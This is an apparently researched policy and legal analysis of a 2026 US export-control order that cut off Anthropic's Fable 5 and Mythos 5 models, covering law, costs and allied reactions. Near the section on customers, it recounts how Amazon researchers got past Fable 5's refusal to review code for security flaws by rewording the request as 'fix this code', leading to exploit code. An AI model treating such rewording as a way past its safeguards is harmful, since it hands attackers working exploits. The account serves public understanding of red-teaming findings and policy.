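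The order reached people inside the United States through the rule on deemed exports. If a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the country, the law treats this as an export to that person's home country. Foreign persons include engineers on temporary work visas, but not citizens or permanent residents. The rule applies only if there has been a "release", and much of the legal dispute is about whether a chatbot's answer counts as one.

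### Is answering a prompt an export?

Suppose an engineer in Toronto asks Fable 5 to check a program. The request goes to a data centre, where the model computes an answer, and the text of that answer goes back to the engineer. If Anthropic has exported something, it must be the model's weights, the text, or the use of the model.

#### Weights

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) calls the weights "the cleanest fit" for export control because they are the technology itself. Sending them to Toronto would clearly be an export, and giving a foreign employee in San Francisco access to them would probably be a deemed export.

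But the weights of a hosted model stay on the developer's servers, so a control on weights would affect Anthropic's foreign staff, not the engineer in Toronto. Rozenshtein notes that those staff could include the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government.

#### Outputs

The regulations define "technology" as information necessary for the development or use of controlled items, which can include equipment and software for cyberattacks. Rozenshtein argues that some of a model's answers could therefore count as technology. If Fable 5 wrote a working exploit for someone abroad, Anthropic might have exported it, just as if an employee had emailed it.

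This theory avoids the argument about "release", because the user plainly receives the answer. But it doesn't naturally cover answers about tax law or poetry. To justify banning all foreign use because of a few dangerous answers, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not block them. Rozenshtein accepts that a precautionary ban might be justified on those grounds, so the legal question depends partly on the disputed facts about the bypass.

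The *Harvard Law Review* essay objects that Lutnick did not write the letter this way. He required a licence for the two models without identifying any class of outputs or the controlled items those outputs would help develop. Future answers also don't exist yet, and BIS has said that potential access to technology is not a release.

Rozenshtein published on June 15, the day before Bloomberg published the letter, and had to guess what the order was based on, whereas the essay could draw on the letter's text. The outputs theory is hard to find in this order, though it might support a better-drafted one.

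#### Remote access

That leaves the theory that letting a foreigner use the model is itself an export. Only this theory fits what happened, since Anthropic shut off use of the models, but it also has the weakest legal basis. Since 2009, BIS has issued advisory opinions that it does not control cloud services, according to *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the AI policy institute IAPS. BIS also explained in a 2016 rule that access counts as a release only if it reveals the technology, and Fable's users never see its weights, architecture or source code.

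One exception is that remote access to controlled technology can count as an export, according to the law firm Freshfields in *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026). For example, a foreign engineer who logs in to an American server and opens a controlled blueprint has received the blueprint. But a person who uses Fable receives only its answers, so the argument is again about outputs.

It is unclear whether Lutnick meant to ban remote use. IAPS points out that the letter referred to "sending or taking" the model out of the country and did not specify which layer of the model the control applied to. On a narrow reading, Anthropic could have kept serving customers and only blocked its foreign staff from accessing the weights. This would have been very risky, because the company faced possible prosecution and officials had made it clear on the phone that they wanted the public model fixed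 or taken down.

#### The distillation argument

Commerce has not defended its reading in court. The *Harvard Law Review* essay predicts that the department would cite distillation. Foreign companies can copy much of a model's ability from its answers, so access to the hosted service might amount to a slow release of the technology. Anthropic would have difficulty dismissing this argument, since it has repeatedly accused DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories of distillation.

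The essay responds by comparing chatbots to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, and a computer runs a translated version called object code. With effort, a skilled person can work backwards from object code to something like the source, yet the deemed export rule covers only source code and expressly excludes object code. If the possibility of reverse engineering doesn't make object code count as a release, it's hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make a chatbot count as one.

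This is a good reply to the legal argument, though the risk remains. Distillation is a reason to worry about customers who send very large numbers of requests, especially rival laboratories, but a much weaker reason to stop one engineer from asking a question. A rule aimed at distillation would limit the volume of requests or name particular companies, and Lutnick's order did neither.

#### The free speech argument

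The US government's other main tool for restricting foreign dealings is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the basis for most sanctions. Its Berman Amendment prevents the president from restricting "informational materials". Legion LegalTech, which sued over the order, argued that Fable and its answers are such materials.

But Lutnick acted under the Export Control Reform Act, which has no such clause. The export regulations contain an exception for software that has been widely disseminated, which the *Harvard Law Review* essay calls "a plausible out" for Anthropic. The exception seems doubtful for a hosted model, though, because customers received answers from Fable, not the software itself. There is also no general rule against the government controlling code. Hoefer (2026) writes in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* that the policy debates after the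 encryption lawsuits of the 1990s settled that the government can control intangible code.

The exception would fit an open-weight model much better, since anyone can download its weights. If so, export law is strongest when someone tries to send a developer's private weights abroad. It is weak against both kinds of open release, because a hosted model's technology stays with the developer and published weights are already public.

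#### Other powers the government might have used

Sanctions law reaches services more easily than export law does. The Treasury's sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud-based services. But if the government used sanctions law, the Berman Amendment would apply, and the Treasury has no direct equivalent of the is-informed letter. Executive Order 13873, a 2019 emergency order on information technology, is an even worse fit because it deals with imports from foreign adversaries. The *Harvard Law Review* essay concludes that no single set of powers squarely supports what Commerce did.

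Rozenshtein is more sympathetic to the government than the sceptics are, and finds the legal framework at least plausible on its face, unlike the Pentagon's supply chain label. Both readings treat the weights as a clear case and remote use as a doubtful one, and they differ mainly over outputs. The text of the letter better supports the sceptics' reading.

### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress had been working on this gap before it became an issue for Claude. On January 12, 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The bill would let BIS regulate remote access to controlled items as well as their export. Its sponsors were mainly worried about Chinese companies that cannot buy advanced American chips but can rent them over the internet.

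The House debate weakens Commerce's case. The bill's sponsor, Representative Mike Lawler, told the House that export controls as written "do not apply to remote access of items", according to the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The bill would have been unnecessary if the law already covered remote access. This evidence is not conclusive, because courts give limited weight to what one chamber later says about an older statute, and legislators sometimes pass bills to clarify a power that an agency already has.

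The Senate has its own version, the U.S. Senate's *Remote Access Security Act* (2025), and the differences matter a great deal for AI models.

| | House bill | Senate bill | Order of June 12 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Users | Any foreign person | Governments, companies and people of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea | Any foreign person |
| Where the users are | Anywhere away from the item itself | Outside the United States | Anywhere, including the United States |
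| Type of access | Any network connection | Rented computing infrastructure | Disputed |
| Items | Anything under US export jurisdiction whose use could pose a serious risk | Only items on the published control list | Two named models |
| Duration | No end date | Ten years | Until BIS withdrew it |

The House version would probably have authorised the June order. It covers finished software that people use online, including chatbots, and seems to cover even a foreign student in Boston using a server in Virginia. The Senate version would not have authorised the order, because Fable 5 was not on the control list, its customers were not renting bare computing infrastructure, and most of them had no connection to the four countries.

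IAPS wants the Senate to widen its bill, but only to cover managed platforms on which a customer can train or run a model. It warns that a law covering all online software would in effect let BIS control access to American AI models, a power it says Congress should grant only with careful limits. That seems right, because a bill about rented chips would be a strange way to create a licensing system for chatbots, and the House debate hardly touched on the possibility.

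At the end of July, the Senate had still not voted on the bill. Freshfields gave it a meaningful chance of becoming law, by itself or as part of the annual defence authorisation act. A 2024 version had stalled in the Senate.

### A lawsuit that ended too early

Legion LegalTech builds legal software on Anthropic's models. On June 23 it sued in the federal court in Washington to strike down the order, The Next Web (2026) reported. Legion said that it had a contractual right to use Fable 5 and that the model was "integral" to its platform, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026). It argued that Commerce had exceeded its statutory powers and disputed that using a hosted model amounts to a release.

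*Legion Legaltech v. United States* ended without what could have been the first ruling on whether a prompt is an export. Commerce lifted the controls a week after Legion filed, and the company dropped the case once it had access again. One of its lawyers, Diana Shutzer, said the case had been about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process" (Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026)). No court has ruled on that question. Commerce could still send a similar letter, and the company that received it would be no better able to predict whether it was lawful.

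Meanwhile, the threat remains useful to the government. At the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera asked how officials could make the next developer cooperate with a voluntary review. According to S&P Global, Kessler replied that companies now know BIS can restrict the spread of their models if they don't follow the route in the June 2 executive order. Critics had inferred such a threat from the order of events, but Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, made the connection himself. His reply considerably strengthens the argument that the voluntary framework has become partly compulsory.

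### What Amazon found, and how serious it was

Both sides agree that Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to do something its safeguards should have stopped, but they disagree about how much it mattered and what happened next.

#### The government's account

The fullest version comes from David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead AI adviser, whom Rozenshtein quotes. According to Sacks, a "highly credible trusted partner" of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a jailbreak that allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon". He said officials asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or take the model down, and the company refused. Sacks accused it of having "prioritized the continued offering of the consumer model over safety". A senior White House official told Politico that the government turned to export controls only after "begging them for hours" to cooperate.

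"Fix it" may have been a harder request than it sounds. Anthropic trained the new classifier at some point in the following two and a half weeks, and probably could not have done so on a Friday afternoon. In practice, officials were probably asking the company to withdraw Fable 5 temporarily. Amodei may have refused that but still been willing to work on a repair. This would explain why each side thought the other had been unreasonable, though nobody has published a record of the calls.

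Kessler has since denied that the decision rested on a phone call from Jassy, saying it was based on the government's evaluation of the risks. He said the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body within Commerce, does such assessments. Yet Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed they were "extraordinarily strong". Both statements could be true if the government thinks even one gap in very good safeguards is too many. CAISI's account would settle the matter, but Krikorian, in *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, writes that the administration told its testing unit to stop publishing while it carried out the order.

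#### Anthropic's account

On June 12 Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. The company had reviewed a demonstration in which Fable 5 identified a few minor, known vulnerabilities, and found that other public models could identify them too. It argued that recalling a model over such a finding would "essentially halt" new releases if the government applied the same standard across the industry.

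By June 30 Anthropic had run a more systematic comparison and found that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, all less capable than Fable, could identify the same vulnerabilities. In one case, Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Every model Anthropic tried could do the same, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small, cheap models.

Anthropic's first statement had not mentioned the exploit code. The omission doesn't make the statement false, but the code makes the government's alarm easier to understand, because a working exploit looks much more like a weapon to an official than a list of bugs does.

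The comparison is strong evidence that Amazon's results gave attackers nothing new. If Haiku 4.5 can write the exploit, then taking Fable away from the public doesn't prevent anyone from getting it. The comparison is weaker evidence about the bypass itself, because researchers often demonstrate a technique on easy targets, and a technique that works on an easy flaw might also work on a hard one that only a Mythos-class model could find. Anthropic says that the bypass exposed no Mythos-level ability and only let through requests from a mostly harmless group that it blocks as a precaution. Anthropic is well placed to know this, but it was also trying to get its best product back on sale.

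#### The security experts' letter

On Sunday, June 14, Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief, published an open letter to Lutnick and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. It was titled "On Transparent AI Cyber Protections", according to SC Media's *100-plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access*. More than 80 people signed it that day, including security leaders at Nvidia and Adobe, and nearly 150 had signed by Tuesday, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026).

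The signatories conceded that Anthropic's models are "quite good at finding flaws" but denied that they are "uniquely good". They wrote that other leading models had the same issue Amazon had flagged (Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026)), and that Chinese open-weight models were only months behind. They argued that the order took a tool away from defenders while attackers still had plenty of alternatives.

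The signatories know the field, and many of them compete with one another, so their agreement carries some weight. They were also customers or potential customers who wanted the models back. Most of what the public knew about Amazon's finding at that point was second-hand, so the letter is better evidence about the general state of AI hacking tools than about this particular bypass.

The general claim has some independent support. Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, cites tests by Britain's AI Security Institute in which GPT-5.5 completed a simulated multi-step cyberattack in two of ten attempts and Mythos Preview in three. With ten attempts each, that is practically a tie. But Mythos 5 is a later model, and Anthropic says it can find and exploit vulnerabilities more effectively than any other model. Anthropic argued that Fable's safeguards kept this extra ability from the public,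 so the signatories' claim that the models are not special goes further than Anthropic's own.

#### Was Anthropic singled out?

Some observers suspected that the government was punishing Anthropic. The Pentagon was still fighting the company in court. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth welcomed the order, writing that "every passing day proves" he had been right to throw Anthropic out of the building. Rozenshtein noted reports that the government had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities.

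Two weeks later, however, the administration asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6, which is evidence against the idea that only Anthropic was at risk of restrictions. Still, OpenAI received a request before its launch, while Anthropic received an order after its launch. Even without a grudge, the government might have issued that order if it learned of a problem only after the launch, but the public record doesn't show whether it would have.

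#### What outsiders could check

| Claim | Who made it | Could an outsider check it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The order covered all foreign nationals and relied on section 744.22 | Reporters who saw the letter | Yes, after Bloomberg published it |
| Other public models have similar hacking abilities | The open letter | Largely, by testing those models |
| Weaker models could reproduce Amazon's results | Anthropic | Only in part, because Anthropic named the models but not the flaws |
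| The bypass gave no access to Mythos-level abilities | Anthropic | No, not without Amazon's report and access to Fable 5 as it then was |
| The bypass made a cyber weapon operable | Sacks | No, for the same reason |
| Anthropic refused to fix or withdraw the model | Sacks | No, because the calls were private |
| The government approved the launch | An unnamed person close to Anthropic | No |
| CAISI judged the safeguards very strong | Anthropic | Only if CAISI confirms it |
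| A China-linked group had gained access to Mythos | A single-source news report | No, and Anthropic says that officials never raised it with the company |

Hoefer is rightly cautious about the last claim. If a Chinese group did have access and officials feared distillation, the references to foreign military intelligence would make much more sense, and the Amazon bypass might have been only part of the reason for the order. But then it is strange that officials said nothing about it to the one company that could have closed the accounts.

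Publishing all the evidence might not end the disagreement, because the two sides seem to apply different tests. Anthropic asks whether a model gives attackers anything they can't already get elsewhere. Hoefer calls this an incremental-risk approach and contrasts it with a capability-based one, in which a dangerous ability justifies control even if attackers can get it elsewhere. The incremental test avoids burdensome restrictions that achieve little. But it requires officials to know what every other model can do, and it may lead them to act too late, since an ability can't be taken back once it has spread.

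For a hosted model, the second worry is less pressing than Hoefer suggests. A developer can close accounts or tighten a classifier within days, so officials have more time to wait for better evidence than they would with an open-weight release. In June, they could have found out in a few days whether Haiku 4.5 could do the same thing. CAISI already tests frontier models, but the government has never published which test results would lead to which restrictions.

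## What withholding costs developers, customers and allied countries

In June and July 2026, government action kept two hosted models from general customers, Claude Fable 5 for 19 days and GPT-5.6 for 13. If a developer sells a dangerous model to everyone, criminals may misuse it and the government may shut it down. But withholding the model means giving up revenue and user feedback while rivals catch up.

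Delaying a release is expensive for a developer because its lead over competitors is temporary. Ben Thompson argues in Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* that Anthropic and OpenAI have together lost tens of billions of dollars building models that open-weight developers, mostly in China, then distil. A developer has to earn back the cost of a model before competitors distil it.

A developer that limits a model to a few dozen corporate users also gets much less data from its use. Thompson thinks real-world use is the most powerful way for a lab to improve its models, and that this is a major reason labs sell subscriptions so far below cost. He cites an estimate that a $200 plan buys $8,000 worth of Claude usage.

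After the June order, developers also had to consider the risk that politics would disrupt a launch. The cloud analyst David Linthicum suggested to Fortune (2026) that OpenAI might now hesitate before its next release, for fear that a similar order would cost it billions in revenue.

### Why a developer might want to withhold

Developers also have some commercial incentive to restrict a model, because a restricted model can sell at a high price. Mythos Preview cost $25 per million input tokens (fragments of text) and $125 per million output tokens, five times as much as Claude Opus 4.6, according to *Anthropic’s New Model, The Mythos Wolf, Glasswing and Alignment* (2026), a summary of Thompson's April commentary. Fable 5, a general-access model of the same class, costs $10 and $50, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*. The list price of Mythos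 Preview is weak evidence of profit, though, because Anthropic had promised its partners up to $100 million in free usage.

Restricting a model also makes it harder to distil, since a developer can watch 50 known organisations much more closely than millions of strangers.

When chips are scarce, withholding a model costs a developer less than it seems to, because the chips can earn money elsewhere. Stratechery's *Mythos, Muse, and the Opportunity Cost of Compute* gives the example of Microsoft, which could have reported faster cloud growth but used the chips for its own products because those earn higher margins. A model developer similarly has to choose between serving a large new model, serving older ones and training the next. Anthropic was so short of capacity in the spring that it was looking for ad hoc deals with other companies' data centres, including one with its rival xAI.

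### Are the warnings marketing?

Calling a model too dangerous to sell also advertises it. Two weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called Anthropic's approach "clearly incredible marketing". He compared it to threatening to drop a bomb on people and then offering to "sell you a bomb shelter for $100 million", as quoted in Shopifreaks' *Sam Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing with Claude Mythos* (2026).

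The AI critic Gary Marcus noted in *The revenge of Claude Mythos* that Anthropic's valuation rose after it warned about the model. Two months later, he wrote, it added some guardrails and sold the model to anyone who could pay, just as companies were starting to limit their AI budgets. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, suspect a similar commercial motive across the industry, since labs that need enormous amounts of capital have a reason to publicise how dangerous their models are.

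Dianne Na Penn, one of Anthropic's heads of product, told Fortune (2026) that the company released Fable 5 because its safeguards had improved and it felt more confident in them. OpenAI, Altman's own company, also weakened his case. Within weeks it limited the release of a cyber model reportedly similar to Mythos, as the policy writer Anton Leicht pointed out in *Cut Off*.

Thompson sympathises with the cynics but accepts that Mythos probably was unusually capable and that the cautious rollout was justified. He thinks Anthropic's staff sincerely believe their safety arguments, which also help the company's business. This worries him more than cynicism would, because people who are sure of their good intentions can excuse almost anything they do.

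The British government's tests are better evidence of whether the model was dangerous than guesses about Anthropic's motives. If the company's warnings were only advertising, they backfired in June, when officials took the danger seriously enough to shut the product down. Still, when a company profits from sounding alarmed, others should measure the danger too.

### What the delays cost

One way to measure a delay is as a share of the time the model was its developer's newest. Anthropic launched Fable 5 on June 9 and replaced it with Fable 5.1 on September 1, 84 days later. Customers could not use Fable 5 for about 19 of those days, or 23%.

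| Model | Period | Length in days | Days closed to general customers | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 9 to September 1 | 84 | 19 | 23% |
| Anthropic's Mythos-class models | April 7 to September 1 | 147 | 82 | 56% |
| GPT-5.6 | June 26 to September 1 | 67 | 13 | 19% |

The second row includes the 63 days when Anthropic chose to withhold Mythos Preview. By this measure, the company lost more than three times as much selling time through its own caution as through government restriction.

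The figure for GPT-5.6 is an upper limit, because OpenAI hadn't released its next major model, Astra, by September 1. OpenAI's real loss was probably smaller still. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that human testers were going to spend two more weeks attacking GPT-5.6 before launch, so much of the 13 days may have gone on work that OpenAI had already planned.

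If a model is the newest for only 12 weeks, each week of delay uses up a twelfth of that time. The 30-day government review in the June 2 executive order would use up 36% of it if the review began when the model was finished. A developer that approached the government earlier, as the order allows, could lose much less.

These shares assume that the successor would have arrived on the same date anyway. They also overstate the lost revenue, because customers could switch to Claude Opus 4.8, which cost half as much per token. The Next Web's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5, a Mythos-class model* reported that Anthropic's revenue was running at more than $47 billion a year just before the shutdown, which is about $129 million a day. If Fable would have brought in a fifth of that, and every customer switched to Opus and used the same number of tokens, Anthropic would have lost about $245 million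 over 19 days.

That is only an illustration. Nobody appears to have published a measurement of the sales or customers that either company lost.

#### Revenue

The shutdown is a poor explanation for the slowdown in Anthropic's growth after the summer, because almost all of the shutdown fell in the second quarter, when revenue more than doubled. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) gives third-quarter revenue as $16.8 billion, up 45% in three months, which implies about $11.6 billion in the second quarter. EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Flags Potential AI Harms and Business Costs* (2026) puts first-half revenue at $16.286 billion, which leaves roughly $4.7 billion for the first quarter.

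Mowshowitz attributes the slower third quarter to other problems, including unpopular Opus models, strong competition from OpenAI, and Fable's data rules. Anthropic keeps everything customers send to Fable for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks, and at launch it did so even for businesses whose plans had promised no storage. Some customers also disliked how often the safeguards interrupted them. One founder told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude partly for this reason. Gating may therefore have lost Anthropic more business than the ban did, though nobody has measured that either.

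#### Investors

Anthropic had no listed shares in June, so the drop reported in FeedBagel's *Anthropic pre-IPO shares drop 3.7% after US government orders shutdown* was in the price of a contract tied to the company's value. Traders had only $8.6 million in that contract. Investors had valued Anthropic at $965 billion, according to Fortune (2026).

*How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026) compares predictions that FutureSearch, a forecasting company, made before and after the order. The central estimates barely moved, but the low end of the range for Anthropic's market value fell from $750 billion to $627 billion, and the estimated chance of a stock market listing by late May 2027 fell from 88% to 78%. Anthropic priced its shares on November 18, 2026, so the long delay that investors might have feared did not happen.

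Anthropic warned in its prospectus that measures similar to the order could recur and cause "significant reputational harm", according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). The prospectus also mentions possible "material revenue losses", but in connection with the Pentagon dispute. The company told investors that its stance on safety might provoke "disproportionate regulatory action", as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*. Prospectuses list things that might go wrong, so these warnings are not evidence that damage has already occurred.

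FutureSearch's forecasts also help assess OpenAI's decision to accept a delay. On June 23, the median forecast was that Fable would return on July 9, after 27 days offline. If a ban on OpenAI's model would last that long, losing 13 days of sales to avoid it makes sense only if the ban is about as likely as not. However, even a small risk of losing half a year of sales could justify a two-week delay, and on June 18 FutureSearch had given a 10% chance that Fable would still be offline after January 2027.

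### Customers who lost the model

Customers had no warning. Woodward and Rogoyski report that businesses that had built the models into their daily work had to stop mid-task. Customers who used Claude through another company's cloud platform lost access at the same time, because the legal duty fell on Anthropic.

Most customers had nobody to claim against. Contracts and continuity plans usually cover a supplier that fails, but here the supplier was obeying a government order and could not fix the problem. Legion LegalTech, the customer that sued, did not blame Anthropic, saying it had "complied with the government’s command under threat of enforcement consequences", according to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*.

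IO+'s *Are we really going to miss Mythos and Fable?* (2026) plausibly judged that the immediate economic effect in Europe would be small, because probably no company there had yet built its whole business around the models. According to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026), Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable and existential" and argued that a company could never regain ground it lost while Fable was unavailable. This is hard to believe, because Fable had been on sale for only three days and Anthropic's older models kept running. The same order a year after launch could do far more damage.

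The order created a longer-lasting problem for companies with foreign staff. Legion is an American company, but some of its developers are Canadians working from Canada. The law firm Steptoe noted that, taken to its logical extreme, the order could force global firms to decide which lawyers may use which tools by citizenship instead of by role. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised companies to consider whether they need internal checks on the nationality of AI users. A cautious employer might keep such checks even though Commerce has withdrawn the order, because another could arrive just as suddenly.

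The order also took a tool away from people who repair software. Elly Rostoum, writing for CEPA, a transatlantic policy institute, describes how Amazon's researchers got past the safeguards. They gave several models code with known and deliberately planted flaws. When Fable 5 refused to review it for security problems, they asked it to "fix this code". Anthropic showed the research paper to the security expert Katie Moussouris, who concluded that the controls "harm US cybersecurity".

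Defenders ask models to fix code every day. Attackers can use the answers too, but a model that refused these requests would be nearly useless to the people Anthropic most wanted to help.

### Leicht's argument that access will become scarce

The foreign members of Project Glasswing, some of them in Japan and South Korea according to Fortune (2026), lost access to Mythos 5 on June 12. Leicht had warned in May that the time when any paying customer in the world could use the best AI was ending, because security worries, a shortage of computing power and US policy would all restrict access and reinforce one another.

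His security argument starts with misuse. A developer gives a dangerous model first to defenders, then to customers it trusts, and to everyone else only when the model is no longer the best. Officials see advantages in this practice, some of which have little to do with protecting the public, and make it a rule. For example, an intelligence agency that secretly exploits software flaws would want to know which of them a new model can find before anyone patches them. Developers will also demand more identity checks to stop distillation, and will hesitate to put model weights in poorly guarded foreign data centres.

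Microsoft can sell one more copy of a program at almost no cost, so it wants every customer it can get. The computing argument is that frontier AI is different because every answer uses scarce chips. Foreign buyers therefore have less bargaining power, and American companies may demand to be served first. Leicht says efficiency gains don't solve this, because they make last year's model cheap while the newest one keeps getting more expensive.

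He also expects that once Washington controls access, it will use that control as leverage. The Trump administration often links unrelated matters in negotiations, for example by threatening to withhold intelligence to break a deadlock over trade.

Much of this soon happened. The June 2 order gave the government first access, and three weeks later OpenAI was showing officials the names of its first customers. But Fable 5 came back for customers worldwide after 19 days. In September Anthropic kept Fable's price unchanged and cut by 75% the cost of reusing text the model had already processed. Only Mythos 5.1, the version with fewer safeguards, stayed limited to vetted partners. So far, access has been less scarce than Leicht predicted.

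He also assumes that countries need the best model because their competitors and attackers will have it. Woodward and Rogoyski agree only in part. They note that much defensive work, such as sorting through logs, reviewing code and deciding which patches come first, does not require a frontier model. A cheaper model under national control would be enough for that work, but it would be less adequate against an attacker with a much better one.

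### Can other countries build their own?

Woodward and Rogoyski argue that the June order proved a government can withdraw a hosted model from its allies within days, without published criteria. They compare this to satellite navigation. The United States kept the ability to deny GPS to others in a crisis, and Europe built Galileo because of that possibility alone, despite decades of alliance.

The comparison explains why allies want independence, but judging by their own figures, few seem able to copy the solution. A satellite system does roughly the same job for many years, while a frontier model is out of date within months. The cost of the final training run for a frontier model has multiplied by about 3.5 each year since 2020. The United States and China control about 90% of the computing power used to develop and run these systems. Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer draws about 5 megawatts,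 and a frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much.

Woodward and Rogoyski therefore recommend that countries take the much cheaper option of running open-weight or licensed models on their own computers for government and critical infrastructure. This would cost each country tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars. They also advise organisations to use at least two suppliers, preferably from different producing countries, and to keep an open-weight model as a fallback and practise switching to it, so that another ban would leave them with a worse model instead of none.

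Leicht also proposes that allied countries offer American companies cheap electricity for data centres in return for guaranteed access to frontier models. A company that broke the agreement would lose power to an expensive data centre. A US order would presumably override such a contract, as one overrode Legion's, but Leicht argues that the companies would then lobby hard against the order. They would also want a large discount for taking that risk.

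### Was it a "kill switch" against Europe?

French politicians from the far right to the far left took the shutdown as proof of dependence on the U.S. Jordan Bardella urged support for the French developer Mistral, and Jean-Luc Mélenchon spoke of "a digital colony of the U.S." The member of parliament Philippe Latombe called the shutdown a clear case of a "kill switch". In *The Anthropic episode*, the law professor Théodore Christakis collected these reactions and argued that the politicians had misread what happened.

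According to press reports, officials first asked Anthropic to withdraw the model for everyone, including Americans. When that failed, they needed a legal order, and Christakis could find no power other than export control that would have worked as quickly. Emergency economic powers require a threat that comes largely from abroad, and the Defense Production Act is better suited to making companies produce things than to making them stop. Export control was available at once, but it can only restrict foreigners. On this reading, the government singled out foreigners because of that legal limit, though the models became unavailable in the United States as well as abroad.

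This account is convincing for the first two weeks but fits less well after June 26, when, according to Woodward and Rogoyski, Commerce let Mythos 5 return only to approved American institutions. For a few days, Washington let its own organisations use a defensive tool that most allied ones could not. This was a stage in a negotiation and not obviously a plan against Europe, but it shows how easily a general shutdown can become a selective one.

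Christakis objects that the order denied the model to a French or British defender of critical infrastructure but didn't restrict an American criminal. He also rejects the claim that Europe is better off without such models, since its banks and hospitals need them to find flaws in their own systems. Both he and his opponents accept that one government could cut off everyone's access overnight, and that government's motive makes little practical difference to a hospital in Lyon that loses the model.

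### What governments and companies did afterwards

The order came days before a G7 summit in France. Andrea Renda of the Centre for European Policy Studies told Fortune (2026) that the other six members were "quite annoyed and upset". France's president warned that European governments could not build on models that someone might switch off overnight. A European Commission spokesperson said the episode showed the need for technological sovereignty, but added that measures should not discriminate against partners.

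Evidence that anyone changed supplier is harder to find. Many national AI programmes predate the ban, so they can't count as responses to it. The British government, for example, launched its £500 million investment in domestic AI firms in April. While the models were offline, Anthropic opened an office in Seoul, signed a safety agreement with South Korea's science ministry and announced deals with Naver and Samsung SDS, according to a vendor's news digest, Pokee AI's *America's First AI Software Export Ban Leaves Anthropic's Flagship Models Dark*. The parties had probably negotiated these deals before June 12, but still went ahead with them.

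The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* predicts that countries worried about losing access may turn to Chinese AI. Using a hosted Chinese service would only shift their dependence from one foreign government to another. Downloading the weights avoids that problem, but Beijing could stop its companies from publishing the next generation of models.

Washington might also interfere with that option. In July, reports that it was considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models prompted a protest letter on behalf of 179 founders and companies. Two days later, Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and others published a statement arguing that a few closed models create single points of failure. OpenAI and Anthropic, which compete with the Chinese models, were not among its initial signatories. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that anyone relying on an open-weight fallback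 should download the weights now and own enough hardware to run them, since a government can close a download site as easily as it closed Fable.

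## Whether restriction concentrates dangerous capability

When a developer withholds a model, some people can still use it. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic's staff, the National Security Agency (NSA) and a few dozen partner organisations could use Claude Mythos Preview, but ordinary customers could not. Withholding the model kept a powerful hacking tool from most criminals, but it also gave those with access an advantage over everyone else. How worrying that advantage is depends on what they could do with the model and how soon others caught up. Others could catch up through either kind of open release, if Anthropic put Mythos on general sale or if someone published the weights of an equally good model.

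### Who could use Mythos, and for what

Anthropic's staff had the model first and with the fewest limits. They could use it to repair or attack software, or to help build the next model. An employee who broke into someone's network would be committing a crime, and the company can log what its staff do with the model. The most likely source of an inside attack is therefore a rogue employee or a stolen account.

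How much a model helps its developer build the next one is harder to judge. If a model speeds up AI research, its developer benefits first and can extend its lead. Anthropic looked for signs that AI had already accelerated its progress, but Mowshowitz notes in *Claude Mythos #3* that the test covered only past progress. Any boost from researchers using Mythos itself would show up only months later. By then Anthropic was selling the same underlying model under the name Fable 5, which reduced its advantage.

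The NSA was using Mythos by late April, according to The Next Web. Because the agency both defends and spies, it can have a newly found flaw patched or keep it secret and exploit it, whereas a software company nearly always wants it patched. Public reports of the NSA's access don't mention what it used the model for. Access to a hosted service would do little to help the agency build its own frontier model.

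Partners could search their own products for flaws, and Anthropic's terms allowed only defensive work. Some partners, such as Google, also train frontier models, but Anthropic could see their requests and close their accounts if they used Mythos for non-defensive work. People in a private online forum got into Mythos on the day of the announcement without any such agreement with Anthropic, so the official list of users may be incomplete.

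### Which abilities were exclusive

Mythos was much further ahead at exploiting flaws than at finding them. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combined about fifteen benchmarks into an index that mostly measures exploit writing. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months). OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released the same month, was three months ahead (interval 1 to 5 months).

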